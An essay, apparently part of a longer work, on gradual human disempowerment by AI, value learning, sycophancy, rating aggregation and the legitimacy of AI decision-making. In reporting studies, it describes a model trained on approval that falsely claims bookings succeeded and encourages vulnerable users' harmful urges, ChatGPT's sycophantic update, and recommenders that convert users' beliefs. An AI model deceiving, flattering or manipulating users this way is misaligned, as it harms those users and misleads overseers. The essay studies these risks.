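*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of self-described rough notes, objects that Kulveit and colleagues never show how everyone would lose power. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, competition from new copies may drive those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax whatever is left. The notes also argue that there is no competitive reason for AI systems to own anything, because a person can let her AI systems make money for her without checking on them. A few owners and officials would therefore keep their influence even if most people lost theirs.

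Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipate this. They expect AI systems to work too fast and on too large a scale for humans to oversee, so owners might have only formal control. The critic replies that if AI systems are aligned, owners can ask a truthful assistant what is happening. The disagreement then depends on whether developers can make AI systems that reliably tell their owners the truth. If they can, the owners will probably stay in control. If the systems are slightly unreliable in ways that people can't detect, even the owners may lose control. The critic doubts that such slight misalignment would last, because millions of AI systems would be working on alignment, and they would either fix it or turn out to be sabotaging the work.

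Competition might still trap owners even if they get honest advice. But the critic points out that only a few dozen people control the leading countries and companies. These people deal with each other repeatedly, which makes agreements easier to keep, and they have strong reason to avoid losing everything. The critic estimates that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

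That number is a guess, and so is Critch's far more pessimistic 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that humanity will gradually hand over control and die out as a result. The critic's reasoning about owners is more persuasive than either number, and it makes rule by a few people look likelier than rule by no one. Everybody else would lose their influence in both cases, so the difference matters mainly for choosing remedies. Spreading ownership widely would prevent rule by a few, but it might make rule by no one slightly more likely, since millions of owners find it harder to agree than a few dozen do.

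The critic also gives a version of the argument that is harder to dismiss. In this version, about 20 companies develop advanced AI, and hundreds more turn it into products. People who let AI systems pursue worthless projects get ahead of their neighbours, so they adopt beliefs that justify doing so. They also prefer assistants that flatter them to ones that warn them. Truthful AI exists, but too few people want it, so companies supply the assistants that flatter.

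All this assumes that property rights hold. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many aristocrats remained rich, so the example is better evidence that owners could lose relative power than that they could lose their property. Owners today can also buy shares in new industries more easily than aristocrats could buy into cotton mills. Property is less secure if machines do the policing, because ownership protects people only if the police will enforce their claims. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz suggested in 2018 that humans might become too weak to defend their property rights.

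People might also notice what is happening and stop it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that stories of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse, so society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although real societies argue, organise and resist. He expects conflict over AI to begin early, perhaps before the technology is very advanced, because people react to what they believe is coming.

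This is a fair criticism of any forecast that treats the outcome as inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they argue that companies and governments that gain from AI would use their growing influence against it. Jedlička doesn't claim that resistance would succeed, and he thinks some of the most serious disruption could come from people's reactions to the prospect of advanced AI, as well as from the technology itself. Workers who strike while employers still need them can win lasting rights, but the same strike ten years later might achieve nothing. People therefore have to react while most of them still have jobs and the danger looks speculative.

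### Measuring a loss of influence

To react in time, people would need to know how much influence they had lost. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, along with how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money those systems spend unsupervised. They also suggest tracking how much popular cultural content people still create, how complex laws are, and whether democratic procedures still affect political results.

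Some of these measures would be easy to misread, because counting who makes decisions doesn't show whose wishes those decisions follow. A company's owners might let an AI system make every purchase and still get what they want. A board of directors that approves each decision itself may be following advice it doesn't understand.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in people's real conversations with AI systems. It connects these conversations to the larger argument through an intermediate stage, in which people compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If these teams win because they are faster, and their work expresses different values than people would express on their own, much of the economy could drift away from human values even while a person approves every piece of work.

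*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a scale of human agency from 0, where people have no meaningful influence, to 1, where they have a great deal. The paper treats the scale as shorthand and acknowledges that a single score doesn't show how influence is divided among people. For example, a country ruled by ten AI company owners might score quite high.

A more revealing test is whether governments keep providing things people want that bring in no profit or revenue, such as care for someone who will never work again. If they keep providing this care as they rely less on taxes from wages, voting still influences them even when they don't need the voters' income. Citizens had less control than they thought if governments cut the care because it doesn't pay for itself.

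## Learning human values from choices that markets have shaped

If people lose some of their power to correct an automated economy, more will depend on what the AI systems running it have learned about people's wants. Nobody can write down everything a household cares about, so developers have AI systems infer much of it from people's behaviour, ratings or words. This is called value learning. A lot of the evidence comes from markets, where people's choices depend on their incomes, the advertisements they see and the products on sale, as well as on what they value.

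### From choices to wants

Researchers usually start from the economist's idea of revealed preference but allow for mistakes. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common formula. The probability that someone chooses option *c* is proportional to the exponential of the utility *U(c)* she expects from it:

*P(c) ∝ exp(β · U(c))*

The number *β* measures how reliably she picks the better option. She chooses at random when it is zero and almost always picks the best option when it is very large.

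A learner, the program that infers preferences, uses the formula in reverse. Suppose someone can watch a drama or a quiz show each evening and picks the drama 73% of the time. With *β* at 1, the learner concludes that she gets one more unit of utility from the drama. If she picked it 88% of the time, the gap would be two units. But the learner can infer only the product of *β* and the gap from her choices, so it can't distinguish a careful person who slightly prefers dramas from a careless person who loves them.

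Developers use almost the same formula in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training chatbots. People choose between pairs of answers, and a program called a reward model learns to score answers so that the chosen ones tend to score higher. Developers then train the chatbot to give answers that get high scores.

Choices depend on more than utility and random error. If a learner sees Ana take the bus to work every day, it will infer that she prefers the bus. But she may not be able to afford a car, or there may be no train. She may wrongly believe that cycling takes longer, or have taken the bus for so long that she no longer considers alternatives. The bus company's advertisements may have persuaded her. A learner that ignores income, available options, false beliefs, habit and influence will attribute their effects to Ana's tastes, and a system that used those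 conclusions to plan a city's transport might never add a train line.

Income causes an error that we can calculate. Suppose a person's utility is the logarithm of the money she has left plus whatever she gets from a product. If the product gives her *g* units and she has *w* dollars, the most she will pay is

*w · (1 − e⁻ᵍ)*

For a gain of 0.01, a buyer will pay up to about 1% of her money. Someone with 20,000 dollars will pay up to 199 dollars, and someone with 200,000 will pay up to 1,990, though both gain the same amount. A learner that treats spending as a measure of desire will infer that the richer person wants the product ten times as much, and so will reproduce the market's welfare weights.

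A developer could correct for this by dividing what people spend by what they have. That would require data on everyone's wealth, and the correction is exact only if utility is logarithmic. A company that uses the learner to predict sales has no reason to make the correction, because the richer customer will pay more.

### Preferences and mistakes

A woman who buys crisps every week may love them, or she may be giving in to a craving she would rather not have. A helpful assistant would add crisps to her cart only in the first case.

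Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a person's preferences cannot be determined from her behaviour alone, however much of it is observed. They describe a person as a combination of a reward function, which gives the value she places on each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all her biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that connects them. She might want nothing and simply behave as she does, want exactly what she does at every moment and never make a mistake, or want the opposite of everything she does and fail every time. All these explanations predict her behaviour perfectly.

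Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't rule out the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program for a sensible explanation already contains everything needed to reproduce the woman's behaviour, and a few more lines would turn that behaviour into any of the absurd explanations. Turning a sensible explanation into its exact opposite takes little more than two minus signs, one for her wants and one for her planning.

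Armstrong and Mindermann argue less formally that the absurd explanations are simpler than sensible ones, because a sensible explanation needs many details about human error. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A good model of human planning would have to include facts like these.

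People can recognise when a friend is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people share "normative assumptions", or beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. An AI system needs such assumptions too, and can't get them from behaviour alone. This problem looks less hopeless than it did in 2017, because language models now train on huge amounts of text in which people judge each other's decisions. But those judgements vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Companies also have a financial interest in which assumptions are chosen. A crisp maker, for example, will sell more if AI shopping assistants assume that a purchase is never a mistake.

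### Why engagement misleads even a kind platform

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that a platform can misread its users even if its only goal is to make them happy. The paper compares the platform to a party host who keeps refilling a bowl of chips because a guest keeps emptying it. The guest may be hoping the host will take the bowl away. If the bowl held salad, refilling it would probably be right.

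In their model, a user has a thoughtful side and an impulsive side. The thoughtful side gets an average value *v* from each item she views, such as a video, but loses *W*, the value of what she could be doing instead. After each item she stays interested with probability *q*. Once she has lost interest, further items are worth nothing to her. But each item also appeals to her impulsive side with probability *p*, and then she moves on to the next one whatever her thoughtful side wants. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's moreishness. If she visits at all, the expected results are

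*items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)*

*net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)*

The second term in each formula covers the items she views after losing interest, each of which leaves her worse off by *W*. The table shows what happens if an item is worth 1.5 while she is interested and her time is worth 1.

| Content | *q* | *p* | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
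| Holds her interest longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.90 | 0.83 | 15 | 0 |

A platform that measures only how long people stay can't distinguish the second row from the third. Viewing rises from 10 items to 14 in both, but the user is better off in one and loses most of her benefit from visiting in the other. If the platform keeps making its content more moreish, she views more until her benefit reaches zero, then suddenly quits. When moreish content is also more enjoyable, her benefit at first rises with engagement, but it is still zero at the level of moreishness that maximises engagement.

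This result is theoretical, and real users may do better or worse. The user in the model predicts her own weakness accurately, so she never ends up worse off than if she had stayed away, but someone who underestimates how long she will keep scrolling could. Kleinberg and colleagues think that even a little information beyond session lengths could help a platform tell tempting content from content that users value on reflection. They also treat the thoughtful side's preferences as the real ones, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. That assumption is usually sensible, but someone might plan to watch only documentaries more out of guilt than because it is good for her.

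### When it pays to change the person

A system scored on how satisfied people are can raise its score by making them easier to satisfy, so their wants may change while the system is trying to learn them. The discussion so far has treated those wants as fixed.

Suppose a music service interacts with a listener for ten rounds and is scored on her satisfaction in each. If it serves her present tastes, it scores 0.6 a round, or 6.0 in total. If it instead spends three rounds playing music she likes less, at 0.4 a round, she comes to like what it can supply most easily, and the remaining seven rounds score 0.9 each, for a total of 7.5. A program that searches for the highest total will choose the second plan, even if nobody designed it to change anyone's tastes. Over five rounds the plans would tie at 3.0, and over fewer the first plan would score higher.

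The total of 7.5 uses her new tastes to score the last seven rounds. If that music would have scored 0.2 per round by her old tastes, the total is only 2.6. But a good music teacher might produce the same numbers, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether someone has exploited the listener or educated her.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extended the standard mathematical model of decision-making in AI so that a person's reward function can change, including in response to the system's actions. A designer must then decide which version of the person should judge the results. They compared eight ways of deciding and found flaws in all of them.

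Recommender systems that learn from clicks roughly score each moment by the user's tastes at that moment. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and rates his first exposure to them at −100, but that exposure makes him a believer, and he rates every later exposure at +100. A system that plans at least three rounds ahead gets the highest score by converting him.

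Letting the original Bob judge everything would prevent this but cause problems in other cases. If Bob were already a believer when the system learned his tastes, the system would try to keep him a believer even if he later changed his mind. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man dreams of being a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him miserable.

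RLHF roughly resembles a third approach, in which people judge a conversation after it ends. This gives the system even more freedom to influence them, because only their final opinion counts. A stricter approach lets the system act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no system. Under this rule, the system would do nothing in Bob's case.

Shortening a system's planning horizon sometimes helps, as in the music example. But a short horizon can also reward clickbait, which gets clicks but eventually loses the user's trust. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

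Another of the eight approaches relies on the tastes a person would have developed without the system, but in a market these aren't neutral either. A listener who cancels one music service will probably join another, which has its own reasons to change what she likes. Philosophers' tests for whether a preference is a person's own might help decide which tastes should count, but the tests often conflict. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without having solved this problem.

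### Training on approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a language model learns from users' approval. Other language models played the users of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and gave it a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected new ones and repeated the process.

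In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed without their knowledge. They tended to give the model poor ratings if it admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that it had made the booking or to suggest that the trip might not be a good idea. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about urges, such as wanting to take drugs again, and it learned to encourage those urges.

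Not all real users would reward such answers, so Williams and colleagues also mixed a few users who did with many who didn't. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged only them. It behaved normally with everyone else, so a developer checking a random sample of conversations could easily have missed the problem.

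Adding ordinary safety training improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The experiment is good evidence that training on approval can teach a model to pick out vulnerable people, but weak evidence about how often this happens. The users were simulated, so their responses don't show how often real people would reward such behaviour, and the descriptions of vulnerable users included hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Larger models might also behave differently.

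A milder problem reached real users in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a model update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, some expert testers thought the new version's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage. It released the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

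In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help if people eventually tire of flattery. But by Carroll and colleagues' reasoning, a system that plans for long-term satisfaction also has a stronger incentive to change what satisfies people.

### How much the ratings explain

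Sycophancy remains common. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when those actions involved deception or breaking the law. The Decoder describes someone who asked whether it was okay to have hung their trash on a tree in a park without trash cans. Reddit users' most popular answer was that visitors are supposed to take their trash home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of cans unfortunate. In the paper's three experiments, with 2,405 participants, a single interaction with a sycophantic AI system made people less willing to take responsibility and make amends.

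It is less clear how much of this sycophancy comes from human ratings. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence. In one set of ratings that Anthropic released, agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But some researchers found sycophancy in models that had not yet been trained on human ratings, though another researcher couldn't reproduce this in OpenAI's models.

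*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) analyzes three collections of human ratings, accounting for whether the user was right. The answers people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the biggest differences often occurred where agreeing was appropriate. The ratings therefore favor flattery in some cases but not all.

Another possibility is that models tend to treat whatever they have just read as true. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that they often move towards a claim even when someone other than the user makes it. If this is right, better ratings wouldn't fully solve the problem, and a seller's description might sway a shopping assistant much as its user's opinion does. This tendency would also be hard to fix, because a model that ignored what it read would be useless.

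Researchers don't agree on which models are the most sycophantic. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes two tests that ranked the same models in opposite orders. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic on the test that mainly measures agreement about facts, and the least sycophantic on the test that measures social flattery. A company's model could therefore pass one test while getting worse on another. Ratings probably contribute to sycophancy, as OpenAI's experience suggests, but they are unlikely to be the only cause.

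### Combining many raters

A chatbot that serves hundreds of millions of people learns from raters who disagree, but the reward model used to train it usually gives each answer a single score. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved in 2023 that standard preference training then acts like a Borda count if raters compare every pair of answers equally often. In a Borda count, an option gets a point each time a voter ranks it above another option.

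Suppose ten people rank three chatbot answers: one blunt, one gentle and one evasive. Six people rank them in that order. The other four rank gentle first, evasive second and blunt last. If first place earns two points, second place one and last place none, the blunt answer gets 12 points, the gentle one 14 and the evasive one 4. The chatbot therefore learns to be gentle, although six of the ten people would rather it were blunt. If the developer had left out the evasive answer, which nobody ranks first, blunt would have won by six to four.

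Gentleness may be a good compromise here, since four people put bluntness last. But another voting rule would have chosen bluntness, and the ratings don't show which rule is right. The developer's choice of which answers to compare also affected the result, probably unintentionally.

A Borda count also does not take into account how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. If most of its users are well off, most ratings will favour answers that leave out grants for low-income students. Leaving out the grants saves richer students a few lines of reading, but a poorer student could lose her place at college as a result.

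Frequent users can also have more influence. If a developer trains on every thumbs up, someone who rates a hundred answers has a hundred times the influence of someone who rates one. People who can't afford the product have no influence, and neither do people who are affected by it but don't use it. The developer would have to choose deliberately to weight everyone equally, or to give more weight to those with the most at stake.

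### What people would want if they knew more

One response to all these problems is to have AI systems aim at what people would want under better conditions. In *Moral Realism* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton imagined Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. Railton argued that what is good for Lonnie is what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of him would want him to want in his actual situation. That would be water or some other clear liquid.

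In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a similar idea to all of humanity. He proposed that a powerful AI system should act on our "coherent extrapolated volition". This is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were, to the extent that their wishes would then agree.

Idealisation works well for Lonnie because he wants to feel better and is wrong about how. What to do is much less clear when better conditions would change someone's aims. The philosopher Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that a fully informed version of a person might be so different from the actual person that she would have no reason to accept its advice. People might also reach different conclusions depending on what they learned first.

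Nobody can observe the idealised person either, so an AI system would have to predict what she would want, which would require normative assumptions about which changes count as improvements. A company that ran the system could choose assumptions that suited it. Even under the right standard, a system that served Parfit's poet would push him into a life he hated if the informed version of him still valued poetry above happiness.

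Correcting false beliefs would also leave in place many tastes that markets created. Someone who learned exactly how advertisers had taught her to want a luxury watch might still want it.

### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences are the wrong target for AI systems. They argue that people often construct preferences on the spot from their reasons and values, and that some values can't be put on a single scale. In their view, an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its role, as a good doctor or teacher does, rather than maximise anyone's preferences. Everyone with a stake in that role would negotiate the standards, which would differ between systems.

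This proposal makes some difficult cases easier. A shopping assistant with a duty to be honest and not exploit a customer's weaknesses can stop recommending payday loans without a complete theory of what she wants. It also wouldn't give a rich customer's wishes ten times the weight, unless the standards for its role required that.

However, markets shape roles as well as tastes. Most people accept that a salesperson may recommend the more expensive product, so an assistant that followed the norms of selling would do the same. Newer roles, such as AI companion, have few settled norms. The people negotiating those norms would also have unequal power, since companies can send lawyers to every meeting and most users will never hear about them. Requiring everyone involved to agree would give companies less control, but it might also let them block any standard that threatened their profits.

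### Changing what companies get paid for

Better standards may not survive if a company loses money by following them. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) describe how a person's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement figure in a recommender system, then a count of daily users for the company, then quarterly revenue for the market. They want to align AI systems and institutions together, using "thick models of value". A thick model would record why someone prefers one thing to another and how that reason fits with the other things they care about.

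One method of learning people's values, by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues, uses a chatbot to interview them about difficult questions, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The chatbot asks what they would pay attention to when deciding. Some people at first cited the Bible and wanted ChatGPT to tell her not to have an abortion, but came to focus on whether she could talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged which values were wiser in a given situation, and the researchers combined these judgements into a map.

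In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. This is encouraging, but people can find an interview fair without noticing that it steered their answers. Edelman and colleagues themselves warn that in long conversations with an AI system, it becomes hard to tell people's own views from suggestions they merely accepted.

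For markets, Edelman and colleagues mainly propose an AI-enabled intermediary that negotiates for a large group of consumers. It would pay suppliers according to how much they helped those consumers flourish, as judged by the consumers' own values. For example, the company behind Nora's chatbot now earns 15 dollars a month whether or not she sings in the choir, and loses it all if she cancels. An intermediary might pay 5 dollars a month for the service and another 10 if Nora was seeing other people as often as she had said she wanted to. The company would then have a reason to remind her about the choir.

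It would also have a reason to influence how she answered the intermediary's questions. The intermediary could reduce this risk by recording Nora's aims before she subscribed, but it would be enforcing old aims that she might have good reasons to drop. Any measure of flourishing could become another stand-in for flourishing itself, and companies have more time and money to game it than the people it is supposed to protect. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that work on thick models of value is still mostly theoretical, and list as an open question how to measure flourishing without inviting manipulation.

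An intermediary would also be spending its customers' money, so suppliers would still work hardest for the people with the most to spend, unless a government paid for everyone's contracts on equal terms.

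## When people may legitimately hand economic decisions to AI

Even an intermediary that understood Nora's values perfectly would need her permission to sign contracts for her. Similarly, a woman who invests more wisely than her neighbour still needs his permission to move his savings.

Legitimacy is the right to make decisions that bind others. Whether someone has this right, whether their decisions are good, and whether people accept those decisions are separate questions. A popular dictator, for example, may govern well without having any right to govern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) explains that philosophers distinguish legitimacy from de facto authority, which a state has when it keeps order and people obey it because they believe it is entitled to rule.

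Suppose Priya lets an AI agent book her flight to Mumbai, a delivery platform lets an AI system set the pay of 40,000 couriers, including Luis, and a city lets an AI system divide a 10-million-dollar repair budget among its neighbourhoods. Suppose also that each system does better than people did, so Priya saves money, meals arrive sooner and the city mends more roofs. Whether anyone had the right to hand over these decisions depends on where authority comes from, and the main theories disagree about that.

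### Consent and the cost of leaving

John Locke held that people are naturally free and equal, so nobody may command another adult without that person's consent. Priya's case fits this principle well because she asked the agent to book a flight, she can stop using it, and the booking mostly affects her. But she consented only to what she understood, so she has not authorised the agent to secretly favour a sponsor.

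Luis tapped "agree" on a long contract and has kept working since. Locke would call his continued work tacit consent. The philosopher A. John Simmons argues that behaviour counts as tacit consent only if everyone understands it that way, people know how and when to refuse, refusing is easy, and refusing wouldn't seriously harm them. David Hume had similarly argued that staying on board a ship doesn't show that a man accepts the captain's authority if he was carried on against his will and could leave only by jumping into the sea.

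People sometimes bind themselves to avoid something terrible, as when they buy health insurance, so a bad alternative doesn't always invalidate consent. This reply is strongest when several insurers compete and none of them caused the illness. It is weaker for Luis if one platform handles nearly all the deliveries in his city.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Private Government* (2017) that firms govern their workers. On her definition, a government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying. It is private if the people under it have no say in how it runs. One of her examples is Apple, which searched its shop workers' bags and made them wait in line, unpaid, for up to half an hour a day.

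Economists have often denied that employers have this kind of power. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz wrote in 1972 that telling an employee to type a letter is like telling a grocer to sell you a can of tuna, since either side can end the relationship. Anderson answers that Mussolini was still a dictator even though Italians could emigrate. Tyler Cowen replies in the same book that leaving a job is usually much easier than she suggests, and that many workplace rules protect other workers.

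Economists can measure how easily workers leave. In 2020 Arindrajit Dube and colleagues studied Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small online jobs, where a worker can switch to another employer's task with a few clicks. They estimated that an employer who cut pay by 10% would lose only about 1% of its workers. If workers were quick to leave for better pay, it would lose nearly all of them. The tasks were short, so the figure may not apply to couriers, but it shows that an employer can have a lot of power over pay even where quitting is easy.

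Luis has a real option to leave if he can soon find similar work and pay his rent in the meantime. It also helps if he can take his customer ratings with him. But if the rival platforms all license the same pay software, the same system will still set his pay after he switches.

Consent also has limits when a decision affects other people. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) points out that when one person shares her data, companies can draw conclusions about people who never agreed to share theirs.

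The city's residents never agreed to its AI system, and moving away is expensive. But most of them never agreed to be ruled by a human council either. Under strict consent theory, nearly every government is illegitimate, so the theory gives the city no particular reason to prefer people to software.

### Authority that helps people do what they already have reason to do

Joseph Raz's test for legitimate authority, which he called the service conception, doesn't require consent. Normally, one person has authority over another if following that person's instructions would help the other act better on the reasons she already has than relying on her own judgement would. The instructions should be based on those reasons, and they replace her own weighing of them. Raz revised and defended this view in *The Problem of Authority*.

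Priya wants a cheap flight on the 12th, so she has good reason to follow the agent if it reliably finds better ones than she does. Raz makes an exception for choices where deciding for yourself matters more than deciding well, such as choosing a gift for a parent. Stephen Darwall objects that Raz's test confuses authority with good advice. A client who ignores an excellent financial adviser may lose money, but she doesn't owe the adviser obedience. Priya likewise seems to do her agent no wrong if she books a worse flight herself.

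Under Raz's test, Luis could have a reason to follow the system's routes without the platform having any right to set his pay. If every courier chose his own orders, ten might go to one restaurant and none to another. A system that assigns the orders can help all of them earn more, and Raz thought coordinating people was one of the main things that made political authorities legitimate. But if the system sets pay at the lowest rate enough couriers will accept, that rate is based on the company's reasons, which Luis doesn't share.

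The city's decision also has two parts. An AI system may predict better than any councillor which roofs will leak next winter. But residents disagree about whether to spend the money on roofs or wheelchair ramps, and knowing more about roofs doesn't settle that.

Raz's test can also give authority to the wrong people. Thomas Christiano adapts a story by Bernard Williams in which George, an opponent of the Nazis, agrees to run their chemical weapons factory because he will do it badly. George would best achieve his aim of slowing production by following their orders, so Raz's test seems to give the Nazis authority over him. Nathan Adams would also require an authority to be trustworthy and accept responsibility for its power. Most companies that run AI systems would claim to meet those conditions, so someone else would have to check whether they do.

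People also need some way of knowing that an authority passes the test, though Placani criticises this condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. Priya can search for a few flights herself and compare prices. Luis sees only his own pay, so he can't tell whether the system treats other couriers better.

### An equal say

Democratic theories start from the fact that people who share roads, schools and laws disagree about them, so nobody can get everything she wants without someone else losing out. An equal vote and a fair chance to take part in the debate let people decide while treating each other as equals. Someone who loses the vote and ignores the result claims more say than everyone else.

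This doesn't rule out automation. On one version of the view, the elected assembly has authority of its own, while officials and courts are means of carrying out and limiting its decisions. A council could then use a budget system much as it uses engineers, as long as the council set the priorities and could overrule the results. The council, not the system, would have to decide how to weigh spending on roofs against spending on ramps.

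Whether Luis should have a vote depends on how much a company is like a state. Anderson thinks they are alike enough that workers deserve a voice in how firms are run. In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers elect half of the supervisory board, though the chair, whom shareholders choose, can break ties. Couriers take a risk when they buy a motorbike for a job whose pay can change overnight, which is a reply to the usual objection that shareholders should decide because they risk their money.

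| | Consent | Raz's test | Equal say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight agent | Legitimate within what Priya agreed to | Worth following if it books better than she does | No vote needed |
| Courier pay | Legitimate only if couriers can afford to leave | Justifies the routes but not the pay | Couriers need a voice |
| City budget | Illegitimate, but so is a human council | Justifies technical rankings but not priorities | Legitimate if elected people set priorities and can overrule it |

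### When nobody can follow the reasons

The council might keep its power to overrule the system but be unable to use that power sensibly. Danaher raises this worry in *The Threat of Algocracy*. An algocracy is a system in which algorithms shape what people can do, as prices do in a market and rules do in a bureaucracy. Danaher argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them. Growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder, so it threatens legitimacy even if the results are good.

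In Danaher's argument, people adopt the systems because they work, not because machines seize power. Amazon, for example, has stocked some warehouses by putting each item wherever there is space. This wastes less room, but workers can't find anything without the software. They know it is meant to improve efficiency but can't follow its choices. Danaher thinks that knowing the purpose isn't enough when a government uses force to carry out its decisions. By his standard, the city's residents would need to be able to examine and challenge the factors that determine which streets get money.

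Danaher doesn't recommend getting rid of these systems, because they can catch tax evaders whom understaffed agencies miss, and may sometimes be less biased than officials. But he finds problems with the obvious remedies. A human reviewer may not understand the system. If only experts can understand it, they become a new elite. Citizens who are each given an AI helper might just defer to it. He cites chess teams of humans and computers, in which top players were sometimes a handicap because they kept second-guessing the machine.

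Lazar makes a more modest demand. He thinks that when the stakes are high, power used to govern people must serve justified ends, follow proper procedures and belong to those with the right to use it. A reasonably competent citizen must also be able to find out whether the last two conditions are met. In one of his examples, a town secretly picks 100 residents at random to enforce its litter rules and keeps no record. None of them can show that they have the job, so the town has given them no authority.

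Most of what Lazar wants explained lies outside the workings of the AI model. He asks which rule a system applied and on what data, whether it treated like cases alike, whether a tiny change would have reversed the result, and who authorised it. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which used averaged income to decide who had received too much in benefits, shows that people can spot a mistake from a plain account of the rule, without understanding neural networks. Suppose a woman earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging makes it look as if she earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, so the system wrongly calculates that she owes money back.

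Lazar thinks governments and companies owe these explanations to the whole political community as well as to the person affected. This helps answer the objection that people would cheat if they knew the rules. The city could explain a fraud detector to elected representatives in private. The platform could show its pay formula to an independent inspector, though Luis would still need to know roughly what his pay depends on.

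A stronger objection is that human markets and bureaucracies are opaque too. Nobody can fully explain the price of bread, and an official may not know her real reason for turning someone down. Lazar replies that an office can explain its decisions by showing which procedure it followed and what evidence it used, even if nobody knows the official's motives. This answers the point about bureaucracies well, though many real offices would fail his test. A budget that councillors settled in a private deal may be harder to examine than one from a documented model, so it is fairer to compare the model with how the council actually works.

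The comparison with markets is weaker, because the platform decides what Luis earns. When hundreds of bakers compete, none of them decides the price of bread, so no baker has power over customers that needs justifying.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues that opacity makes rule by algorithm illegitimate only by leading to violations of the public's rights and of the obligations owed to them. This seems right about Priya, who doesn't understand how her agent searches but loses little, because she can see the price and refuse to pay. But if Luis can't learn why his pay fell, he can't appeal effectively.

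### Fair principles among people who disagree

Even a perfectly open system needs an aim, and people disagree about what it should be. The philosopher Iason Gabriel thinks we should seek principles that are fair to people with different moral views, without first settling which view is true. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), he borrows John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society, so they can't favour themselves. Gabriel suggests that people choosing this way might require AI to benefit the world's worst-off people.

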